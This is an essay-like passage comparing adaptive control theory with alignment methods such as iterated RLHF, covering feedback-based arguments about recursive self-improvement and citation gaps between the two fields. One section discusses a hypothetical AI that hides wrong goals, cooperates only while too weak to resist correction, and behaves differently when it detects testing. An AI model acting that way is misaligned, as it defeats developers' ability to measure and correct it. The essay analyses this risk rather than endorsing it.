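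Engineers can sometimes drop an assumption if they accept worse behavior at first. In 1983 Nussbaum found a way to control a plant without knowing the sign of its gain. The controller switches between positive and negative feedback, more strongly each time, until the error dies out. For the plant $dx/dt = x + bu$, one version applies $u = k^2\cos(k)\,x$, where $k$ starts at zero and grows at the rate $x^2$. If $x$ starts at 1, it climbs to about 2.3 when $b = 1$ and about 7.1 when $b = -1$ before falling to zero. A developer who used this method on a language model would have to train it in the wrong direction for a while.

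The proofs assume that some setting of the parameters would produce the desired behaviour, and large networks satisfy this assumption better than the classical models do. Vernade and colleagues compare it with the assumption in reinforcement learning that the model class contains an optimal policy. A network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so a suitable setting probably exists, though training may still fail to find it.

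### Why few proofs cover hidden layers

Most proofs for neural controllers assume that the hidden layers are fixed and only the output layer adapts. The network's output is then $W^{\top}\phi(x)$, a weighted sum of fixed functions, so the linear theory applies. Emami and colleagues describe a popular variant, the extreme learning machine, which sets the hidden layer at random and trains only the output weights. They note that simple networks of this kind are easier to analyse but may need more units than deep ones.

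If a hidden layer adapts too, the cancellation in the Lyapunov proof fails. Let $f$ be a nonlinear function of one unknown parameter $\theta$, and suppose that the tracking error follows $\dot e = -ke + f(\theta) - f(\hat\theta)$. With the gradient rule $d\hat\theta/dt = e f'(\hat\theta)$ and the function $V = \tfrac12(e^2 + \tilde\theta^2)$, where $\tilde\theta = \hat\theta - \theta$, the derivative is

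$$\dot V = -ke^2 + e\left[f(\theta) - f(\hat\theta) + \tilde\theta f'(\hat\theta)\right].$$

If $f$ is a straight line, the bracket is zero and $V$ can never rise. If $f(\theta) = \theta^2$, the bracket equals $\tilde\theta^2$, so $V$ rises at a rate of 3 when $k = 1$, $e = 1$ and the parameter error $\tilde\theta$ is 2.

For a convex $f$ the bracket is never negative, so it is harmful only when $e$ is positive. Engineers can therefore keep the gradient rule for negative errors and use a different correction, found by a worst-case calculation, for positive ones. Annaswamy and Fradkov report proofs of this kind for convex and concave functions, and an extension to some networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

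Deep networks are generally not convex in their weights. Even a two-layer network with one weight per layer, which computes $w_1w_2x$, is neither convex nor concave in those weights. At $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ both gradients vanish, so learning stops however large the error is. In 2021 Annaswamy and Fradkov knew of very few proofs for controllers whose hidden layers adapt. According to Vernade and colleagues, SAC and TD3, two of the algorithms in the HalfCheetah test, have no convergence guarantee with neural networks, and the usual way of updating their value estimates can diverge.

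Some researchers train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function. They then have to check that this function decreases everywhere, since even a small region where it rises can invalidate the proof. For a plant with 12 state variables, ten grid points per variable require $10^{12}$ checks, which still don't cover the states between grid points.

### More parameters than anyone can identify

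A proof that the weights converge to their true values would be of little use for a large network, because those values aren't unique. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 1,000 units has more than $10^{2567}$ equivalent orderings. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. No input, however rich, can distinguish these settings. Even for a linear model with a billion parameters, whose true values may be unique, Boyd and Sastry's condition would require a command containing half a billion sinusoids.

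Anderson advises engineers to use no more parameters than they need, since spare parameters allow the estimates to drift. The success of very large models seems to contradict this advice, because larger networks often predict better, even when they have enough parameters to fit their training data exactly.

A model with two parameters helps reconcile the two. Suppose it predicts $\theta_1\phi_1 + \theta_2\phi_2$, and every training example has $\phi = (1, 1)$ and a target of 2. Any two parameters that sum to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero ends at $(1, 1)$, because each update changes both parameters equally. The pair $(11, -9)$ fits just as well, and the two models agree on every new input with $\phi_1 = \phi_2$. But for $\phi = (1, 0.9)$, the first predicts 1.9 and the second predicts 2.9.

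Anderson's advice concerns an estimator that never stops running. Small errors in its regressor can move its estimate from $(1, 1)$ towards pairs like $(11, -9)$, and the data do not correct this drift. Developers of large models usually start from small weights, train for a limited time, and freeze the weights before release, so drift has much less time to build up. The advice would matter more for a model that kept learning after release from data that its own answers had influenced.

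### Guarantees about predictions

An engineer can bound the prediction errors without knowing whether the parameters converge. Consider the normalised update in discrete time,

$$\hat\theta_k = \hat\theta_{k-1} + \frac{\phi_k e_k}{1+\|\phi_k\|^2}, \qquad e_k = y_k - \phi_k^{\top}\hat\theta_{k-1}.$$

If the model is linear and there is no noise, each update reduces the squared parameter error by at least $e_k^2/(1+\|\phi_k\|^2)$. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the reductions over all steps satisfy

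$$\sum_k \frac{e_k^2}{1+\|\phi_k\|^2} \;\le\; \|\tilde\theta_0\|^2 .$$

If the estimate starts at a distance of 10 from the truth and the regressor's length never exceeds 1, the predictions can be wrong by more than 0.1 at most 20,000 times. This limit holds without excitation and, for the same starting distance, is the same for ten parameters as for ten billion.

The bound doesn't restrict when those errors occur. If the inputs hardly vary for a year and then change, most of the errors may come after the change. The proof also fails for a network that learns new features in its hidden layers. Very wide networks trained in small steps behave almost like linear models, so the result may hold approximately for them.

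Frozen models allow a simpler statistical guarantee. Suppose that 10,000 test prompts are a random sample of those the model will meet in use. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then puts the true failure rate within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the network's size. The guarantee no longer holds once the mix of prompts changes or developers update the model.

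Regret bounds can cover a system that is still learning, but they limit only the total loss. A regret of 1,000 over a million steps could mean a loss of 0.001 at every step or one loss of 1,000. A regret bound is therefore a poor substitute for a stability guarantee when a system could do serious harm in a single step.

### The case for feedback

Some alignment researchers think that feedback could work without detailed knowledge of the system, even during *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then does the same. A common worry is that developers would have to get the first system's values exactly right, because any error could grow from one generation to the next. Researchers who favor feedback compare the problem to sending a rocket to Mars, which engineers do by measuring and correcting its course on the way, without needing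 perfect aim at launch.

The argument has real force when developers can measure the deviation. Suppose that a deviation $d$ from the intended values grows by half in every generation. Left alone, a deviation of 0.01 reaches 33 after 20 generations. If developers subtract a fraction $c$ of it before each new generation, it follows

$$d_{k+1} = 1.5\,(1-c)\,d_k ,$$

and shrinks for any $c$ between one third and five thirds. They could therefore badly misjudge the strength of their corrections and still succeed.

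The optimists also point out that a controller can be far simpler than its plant, as a thermostat is simpler than the house it heats. They expect a system kept close to its target to behave simply enough that a rough model will suffice. AI developers also have unusual advantages. They can read every weight and activation, fine-tune a model, and pause after each generation to finish testing. The optimists would start with a reasonably well-aligned model, test it for as many kinds of misalignment as possible, and rehearse the whole procedure on weaker systems.

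### What the loop may lack

Critics object that this loop has no defined target and no reliable sensor. Engineers can state a spacecraft's destination in coordinates, but no one can write down the intended values this way. The critics add that if developers could measure a model's distance from those values, they could eliminate that distance through training and would hardly need control theory.

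Feedback can't correct errors in its own sensor either. In the example with $c = 0.5$, a test that always reads too high by $s$ makes the deviation settle at $-3s$. A deviation that no test detects still grows to 33.

The optimists can answer part of this. Training won't prevent later disturbances, so developers would still need to keep measuring. A controller can also work with only a rough idea of which way to push. But the direction has to be right, so the argument again depends on assuming that the sign of the gain is known.

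Delay reduces the tolerance for error. If developers act on a measurement from one generation earlier, $c$ must be between one third and two thirds. If the measurement is two generations old, no value of $c$ works. A controller that predicted the growth could do better, but it would need a more accurate model. Pausing removes the delay only if the harm shows up during the pause.

Critics also expect self-improvement to proceed in jumps, with new behaviour appearing once a system passes some threshold of ability. Control theory has a precise result about how much uncertainty feedback can handle, in work by Xie and Guo from 2000 that Annaswamy and Fradkov cite. The plant is

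$$y_{k+1} = f(y_k) + u_k + w_{k+1},$$

where $w$ is a bounded disturbance and the controller doesn't know $f$. Let $L$ be the steepest slope that $f$ may have. Some controller can keep the output bounded for every such $f$ if $L$ is below $\tfrac32 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.91$. At or above that value, every controller fails for some $f$, even though it measures the output exactly and can apply any input it likes. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, but it shows that feedback can't make up for unlimited ignorance.

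A capable system might also resist correction. Many pessimists fear that the first system will already have the wrong goals and will cooperate only while it is too weak to gain from resisting. This argument doesn't require small errors to grow. Tests might show almost no deviation until the system was strong enough to act, and this is harder to rule out when a system can tell that it is being tested. The optimists' plan assumes a first model aligned well enough to help keep its successors aligned, so much of the dispute is about whether developers can know that they have such a model.

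### Do drift and bursting weaken the case?

Drift and bursting weaken the case for feedback mainly when the controller learns, rather than following a fixed rule as a thermostat does. Every simulation by Rohrs and colleagues began with settings at which the loop was stable, so it would have stayed stable if the controller had never adapted. But developers would have to keep revising their tests and reward models as AI systems became more capable, which would make the loop adaptive.

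Bursting also shows that a system near its target can be hard to control. In Anderson's example, the loop held its set point so well that the data no longer constrained the estimates, which then drifted towards instability. A long run of good test results could likewise leave developers without information about the parts of a model that had changed. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider a neural control loop highly prone to bursting if the network is trained thoroughly on one plant and the plant then changes unexpectedly, and they call the analysis of such loops an open problem.

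In *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, Anderson and Gevers identify three difficulties that optimists about guarantees for AI would also face. Models are almost never exact, engineers can't know in advance whether an unknown plant can meet their objective, and signals can become extremely large before the loop converges. They propose limiting each change of controller using the Vinnicombe metric, which measures how differently two plants can behave under feedback. Alignment has no accepted equivalent for comparing two versions of a language model.

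Guarantees also depend on how large a correction can be. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, adaptive controllers with limited inputs can keep a stable plant bounded from any starting point, but an unstable one only if it starts within a certain region. For the plant $x_{k+1} = 1.5x_k + u_k$ with inputs between −1 and 1, no controller can bring the state back once $|x|$ exceeds 2. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues on repeated RLHF suggest a similar limit. When each round continued from the last policy, fresh judgements did not correct a policy that had gone too far in the first round.

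Vernade and colleagues had more success with simple feedback around a learned policy. They trained a policy to control the HalfCheetah robot, then froze it. The frozen policy chose target angles for the six joints, and a low-level controller turned these into motor commands, adapting one gain for each joint. After 200,000 steps, they halved the damping in the joints. Performance dropped sharply without adaptation, but the adaptive controller largely restored the original joint behaviour, so the policy could still control the robot effectively.

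To make this work, they used a step size of $10^{-7}$ and set limits by hand that kept the adapted gain between −0.3 and 0.3. They also reset the reference model to the robot's actual state at every step, which they say gives up the theoretical guarantee. The controller also had a measured angle and a known target for every joint, and alignment has no equivalent of either.

Engineers have sometimes let a neural network learn without letting it control the system. According to Emami and colleagues, NASA and Boeing's F-15B flew in 2003 with networks that updated a model of the aircraft during flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of that model. AI developers could similarly run an updated model alongside the old one and compare their answers before releasing the update.

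Engineers eventually made adaptive control robust, so the classical failures do not show that feedback is hopeless. But their remedies relied on prior knowledge, such as the size of the disturbances or a safe range for the parameters. A leak, for example, pulls the parameters towards a chosen value, which must be safe. A developer can use an earlier model as that value if the earlier model was safe. The optimists' case is therefore stronger for small, measurable deviations from a model that people already trust than for the whole course of self-improvement.

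### Formal control across ten layers

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) proposes that alignment researchers keep their empirical methods but ground them in formal optimal control. He argues that results from tests of particular models are hard to generalise, and that researchers have no common way to work out how their methods interact. His *Alignment Control Stack* divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers. The lowest layers cover hardware, software and the model's architecture. Training, behaviour and interpretability come next, followed by human preferences, interactions between AI systems, and society.

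Each layer has its own measurements and means of control. Ideally, engineers would prove a property of one layer, such as a limit on how strongly it amplifies disturbances, and those working on the next layer could rely on it. They could then reason about the whole system without modelling every detail. This approach should also expose conflicts between methods, such as the way poor training data can undermine a sophisticated filter on the model's answers.

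Perrier accepts that large models are too complicated for exact analysis, but argues that stochastic and robust control were made for uncertain systems and that even an approximate model can yield useful safety bounds. He answers the objection that an optimiser will exploit any flaw in its objective by saying that engineers can design for the worst case within a stated range of errors. This is the best argument for his approach, because a formal bound at least makes its assumptions explicit.

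His worked example shows how demanding those assumptions are. It links the weights $w$ to a safety score $y$ through

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top}w_t + v_t,$$

where $u$ is the training update and $\xi$ and $v$ are noise. A Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, estimates the weights from the score. A linear controller then uses the estimate to choose the update. The example treats the weights as hidden and $c$, which turns weights into behaviour, as known. For AI developers it's usually the other way round. They can read the weights but don't know how those weights determine whether the model is safe.

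The score also measures only one direction in the space of weights. Suppose there are two weights and $c = (1, 0)$. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 disturbs the second weight at every update, that weight's typical error grows to about 1 after 10,000 updates without changing the score. Perrier calculates the filter's gain from its steady-state equation, which has a solution only if the noise acts in a single direction. The example thus contains the parameter drift that control engineers tried to prevent in the 1980s.

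Optimality doesn't guarantee robustness either. Vernade and colleagues cite work on optimal designs that lack robust stability, including a 1978 paper in which Doyle showed that this combination of Kalman filter and linear controller has no guaranteed stability margins. With one choice of parameters in his example, the optimal loop becomes unstable if the plant's gain is just over 1 per cent higher than the model's. Robust control, which Perrier also recommends, can protect against such errors, but someone has to specify how large they might be.

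Perrier treats interactions between AI systems as a game in which each system's best strategy depends on the other's. Solving the game's equations on a grid quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. For two systems with ten variables each, a grid with ten points per variable would need $10^{20}$ points. Perrier acknowledges this and suggests looking for approximations that require less computation.

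For now, the stack is easier to defend as a way to organise questions than as a source of guarantees. For instance, before the GPT-4o update, it could have prompted OpenAI to ask which measurement would reveal a harmful side effect of the new reward signal, a question that doesn't require a model of the network's dynamics.

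## Why is the earlier work missed and renamed?

Researchers miss the earlier work mainly because they look for recent papers in their own field, where similar ideas have other names. But a missing citation does not always mean that somebody overlooked a useful result, since some of the older results would not have solved the newer problem. Control theorists have also been slow to connect results within their own field.

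### Two sets of names

Many ideas from adaptive control have a counterpart in machine learning with a different name.

| Adaptive control | Machine learning | How close are they? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Environment | Nearly the same: the system that responds to the actions |
| Dual control | Exploration and exploitation | The same dilemma, usually with simpler solutions in machine learning |
| σ-modification | Weight decay | The same formula under plain gradient descent |
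| Persistence of excitation | Coverage | Related conditions with different guarantees |
| Cost-biased estimation | Optimism | The same form, with cost in place of reward |
| Iterative identification and control design | Iterated RLHF | A similar loop with a different unknown |

A search for "σ-modification" finds papers on adaptive control, and a search for "weight decay" finds papers on neural networks. Neither search leads to the other literature unless it returns a paper that uses both names. Someone who knows only one name has no reason to suspect there is another.

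Psychologists have names for two mistakes people make when they judge ideas by their names. In 1904 Edward Thorndike described the *jingle fallacy*, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley described the *jangle fallacy*, the assumption that two things differ because their names differ. Treating σ-modification and weight decay as unrelated is a jangle fallacy.

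The word "adaptive" invites a jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Bai and colleagues' paper on loss spikes in Adam lists 47 references, seven of which have "adaptive" in the title. All seven are about methods that adjust the step size in training, not about adaptive control. A researcher who searched for "adaptive" and "instability" would find a great many papers on optimisers before reaching Rohrs's work.

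Terminology also varies within machine learning. Xie and colleagues count new judgements in every round as part of online RLHF, but Song and colleagues do not. Xie and colleagues also use a measure of how hard exploration is that already had three names: sequential extrapolation coefficient, eluder coefficient and decoupling coefficient. The papers they cite for these names date from 2022 to 2024, so one quantity can get several names within a single field in a few years.

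### Five reference lists

Checking reference lists is a direct but crude way to see whether machine learning papers cite adaptive control. The table covers five papers whose results resemble work in the control literature.

| Paper | Subject | References | On adaptive control | From before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Loss spikes in Adam | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Xie and colleagues | Exploration in RLHF | 74 | 0 | 1 |
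| Song and colleagues | Coverage | 66 | 0 | 2 |
| Wolf and colleagues | Iterated RLHF | 46 | 0 | 1 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Reward models under a changing policy | 42 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 275 | 0 | 8 |

None of the 275 references is about adaptive control. No title contains terms such as "plant", "excitation" or "dual control", though "exploration", "coverage" and "weight decay" all appear. One reinforcement learning paper has "system identification" in its title.

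Five papers are a very small sample. Even if 45 per cent of all such papers cited adaptive control, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of five chosen at random did. These five were also not chosen at random, since each had a result that looked familiar from control. A reference list also shows only what authors cited, which may be less than they knew.

As the last column shows, only eight of the 275 references date from before 2000, when most of the classic work on adaptive control was published. Four of those eight are to the same paper, Bradley and Terry's 1952 article on paired comparisons. Authors who cite so little from that period will miss older work in nearly every field, so the zeros are weak evidence that they neglect control theory in particular.

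### Citation age and insularity

Larger studies confirm that AI papers cite mostly recent work. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh and colleagues examined about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. About 62 per cent of the references were to work from the previous five years, and 17 per cent to work more than ten years old. In the five lists above, only 9 per cent of the references are that old.

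Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. In the AI fields, the average age of a reference fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. They attribute the drop to how quickly these fields produce new results rather than to a bias against old ones.

A simple calculation supports their reading. Suppose that authors had no preference for new work and picked references at random from everything their field had ever published. If that body of work doubles every $D$ years, the share of references more than ten years old would be

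$$2^{-10/D}.$$

For a field that doubles every three years, this share is 10 per cent, about the same as in the five lists. Growth alone could therefore produce reference lists made up mostly of recent papers. It also makes old results harder to find among the new ones, without making them less relevant.

The same calculation can't explain why authors stay within their own field. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle and colleagues (2023) measured how widely natural language processing papers spread their references across fields, using an index that is zero when all references go to a single field. The index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022.

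There is less evidence about AI safety. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between them. Safety researchers probably work even less with control engineers than with ethics researchers, who attend the same conferences as they do, but the study did not measure that.

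### Four papers in one month

The optimistic bonus in RLHF allows a better test of the causes, because several groups published it at almost the same time. Xie and colleagues posted their paper on 30 May 2024 and mention two "concurrent and independent" works from just before. One of these, *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024), lists Xie's paper and two others as concurrent. According to Mei and colleagues, the four methods differ mainly in the set of answers against which they measure the reward.

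The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such discoveries, 17 of which involved four independent discoverers. Merton thought a discovery becomes likely once the necessary tools and questions are in place, so it does not depend on one exceptional person.

This explanation fits the bonus well. The optimistic principle requires the value of the best policy under each candidate reward, which normally takes a lot of computation. DPO's 2023 formula reduces this value to an average of log-probabilities, so Xie and colleagues could describe their method as a one-line change to DPO. Within a year of the formula's appearance, several groups had used it for the same purpose.

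Mei and colleagues say that reward-biased exploration in reinforcement learning inspired their method, and the work they cite for it includes Kumar and Becker's 1982 paper on adaptive control. Xie and colleagues do not cite that paper. Both groups had the same idea in the same month and faced the same pressure to publish quickly, so speed alone can't explain why only one of them cited the control work. Mei's paper is not in the five lists above because it is of interest here for its citation of Kumar and Becker, and including it would bias the count.

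### Which causes hold up?

Training and venues explain the difference better. In 2020 and 2021, Kumar had co-written several machine learning papers on the method, under the name "reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation". Mei and colleagues cite these papers alongside the one from 1982. So the old result reached them through its original author, who had published it where machine learning researchers would read it.

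The other papers also cite older work that their authors knew from their own research. Ackermann and colleagues build on a statistics paper from 2000, but they also cite a 2011 paper on a related technique that Sugiyama, one of the colleagues, co-wrote. The paper in Song and colleagues' list with "system identification" in its title is by Ross and Bagnell, and Bagnell is also one of Song's co-authors. These examples suggest that researchers are willing to cite old work, but mostly from literatures they already know.

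Differences in notation seem to matter less. Bai and colleagues describe Adam as a "linear time-varying system", separate its fast and slow variables, and freeze the slow ones to analyse stability, all of which is ordinary language in control engineering. For one step they use three inequalities that control engineers call the Jury test, and cite a mathematics textbook on difference equations as the source. They had picked up the vocabulary and methods without the control papers behind them.

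This may be a case of what Merton called *obliteration by incorporation*, in which an idea becomes so widely accepted that people use it without citing, or even knowing, its source. Few papers that use weight decay cite the statisticians who introduced the penalty in 1970, yet hardly anyone would say those statisticians have been overlooked. Xie and colleagues similarly present optimism as an established principle of reinforcement learning. They did not need to rediscover the general idea, only to find a form that works for language models.

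Fast publication probably has some effect on how far back authors look. Xie and colleagues had time to discuss papers posted just before their own, and Mei and colleagues added a paragraph about concurrent work after posting their first version. Authors who fear that someone else will publish first have a strong reason to watch the newest papers. They have much less reason to look for a precedent from 1982, because reviewers who haven't heard of it either won't dispute their claim to be first.

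### When the old result would not have been enough

Researchers sometimes leave out the older work because it addresses a different problem. Kumar and Becker's bias would fail if copied directly into RLHF. In its RLHF form, the method minimises $\ell(r) - \alpha V(r)$, where $\ell(r)$ is the loss on people's comparisons and $V(r)$ is the value of the best policy. Adding 1,000 to every score leaves $\ell$ unchanged but raises $V$ by 1,000, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the expression falls by 100. Adding larger constants lowers it without limit, so it has no minimum.

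Control engineers don't have this problem, because they know the cost function but not the plant. Mei and colleagues solved it by requiring the average score on a fixed distribution of answers to be zero. They could have taken the principle from the 1982 paper, but not this correction.

An old remedy can also fail in the new setting. Control engineers dealt with the MIT rule's instability by adapting more slowly, and a developer might similarly try to prevent Adam's loss spikes by lowering the learning rate during training. Bai and colleagues prove that the usual schedules can't keep Adam stable on a simple quadratic loss if its memory is long enough. Stability depends on the effective learning rate, $\gamma/\sqrt v$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and negligible gradients, $\sqrt v$ shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 20,000 steps. A learning rate that falls like $1/\sqrt t$ shrinks by a factor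 of only 141, so the effective learning rate grows about 156-fold.

Theorems are even harder to transfer. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues compare iterated RLHF with performative prediction, whose convergence theorem requires that a small change in the model change the data only slightly. They note that a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that iterated RLHF converges. Although they found and cited this closely related literature, they still had to run the experiment.

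### Links between the fields

The two fields have never been fully separate. In 1992 Sutton, Barto and Williams published *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* in a magazine for control engineers. A direct controller improves its control law without first estimating a model of the plant. Williams also published the REINFORCE paper that year, which both Song and Ackermann cite. Anyone who looked up his other work from 1992 would have found the paper with Sutton and Barto, whose title connects the two fields.

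Ross and Bagnell's paper, which Song and colleagues cite for its treatment of coverage, also links the two fields. Ross and Bagnell study how to learn a model for designing a controller when no model in the chosen class matches the real system. They propose repeatedly collecting data under the current controller and refitting the model, which is close to what control engineers had been doing since the 1990s.

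Some AI researchers know this literature, and more recent papers make the connection their main subject. In 2019, Gaudio and colleagues, including the control theorist Annaswamy, compared the two fields' update rules. Perrier proposed formal control as a foundation for alignment in 2025, and Vernade and colleagues wrote a joint introduction to reinforcement learning and control in 2026. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* used a control engineer's plot to explain neural network training.

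Don Swanson, an information scientist, studied a more extreme kind of separation. In 1986 he noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others described abnormally viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other, and nobody had suggested fish oil as a treatment. Swanson called such a connection *undiscovered public knowledge*, because all its parts had been published but nobody had put them together.

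Control and machine learning are not that isolated from each other, but some combinations of their ideas may still be untested, such as applying the windsurfing rule of small redesigns to repeated RLHF.

### Delays within control theory

Control theorists were also slow to make connections, even without a language barrier. Åström and Bohlin presented the excitation condition in 1965. By Anderson's account, engineers connected it with bursting only much later, and his own paper attributing bursts to poor excitation appeared in 1985. In those twenty years, the people who built adaptive controllers could easily read the identification literature, and many of them knew the people who wrote it.

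They also lost track of conditions that their own theorems required, as in the mistaken claims about convergence rates that Jenkins and colleagues criticised. Control engineers renamed earlier work too. σ-modification appeared in 1984, fourteen years after statisticians introduced their version of the penalty, ridge regression.

These delays weaken the idea that a common vocabulary would have prevented the rediscoveries. People often recognize which old theorem matters only after a conspicuous failure. The excitation condition looked like a technical requirement for accurate estimates until engineers had to explain why loops that had long worked suddenly became unstable.

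### What renaming costs and what it adds

The most serious cost of renaming is that a method may travel without the conditions under which it works. Bai and colleagues' analysis relies on freezing Adam's slow variable at each step and checking whether the frozen system is stable. In general this check can give the wrong answer. Take a system with two state variables that alternates between the updates

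$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Repeating either update alone brings every state to zero within two steps, so both frozen systems are stable. But if the system starts at $(0, 1)$ and alternates between the two updates, the state goes to $(2, 0)$, then $(0, 4)$, then $(8, 0)$, and grows without limit.

In 1969 the control theorist Charles Desoer proved that the frozen check is valid if the system changes slowly enough, and his proof gives a way to calculate how slowly. Bai and colleagues know that they need slow change, and they justify assuming it by citing the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999. But they give no limit on how fast the system can change, and one of their own examples uses a $\beta_2$ of 0.5, with which $v$ can halve in a single step. Their experiments agree with the analysis even there, so the missing limit did no visible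 harm, but with Desoer's theorem they might have been able to say when it would.

Rediscovery also wastes effort, although it is hard to say how much. A control engineer from the 1990s could have warned RLHF developers that a model fitted to one controller's data may fail under the next controller. But developers would still have needed experiments like those of Gao and of Wolf to learn how far a policy can safely move, because no control paper contains that number. Missing a warning probably does more harm than missing a theorem, since people may deploy a system that they would otherwise have tested further.

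A new setting can also make an old idea more general. Kumar and Becker's bias favours optimistic models, which helps when a system can collect new data. Mei and colleagues noticed that reversing the bias's sign favours pessimistic models, which is safer when the data are fixed and nobody can test a guess that looks good. The same formula covers both cases, with the sign depending on whether new judgements are available. Mei and colleagues describe their work as the first extension of the method to fixed data and to RLHF.

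Rediscovery can also confirm a result, but only to the extent that it is independent. The four papers from May 2024 all built on DPO's formula and the same assumption about how people choose between answers. If that assumption is wrong, it is wrong in all four, so their agreement adds little. The agreement between Mei's or Xie's method and the control work is more informative, because Campi and Kumar proved their result for linear plants with Gaussian noise and the RLHF papers assume neither. The same bias helps under these different assumptions, which suggests that the principle does not depend on the details of either problem.
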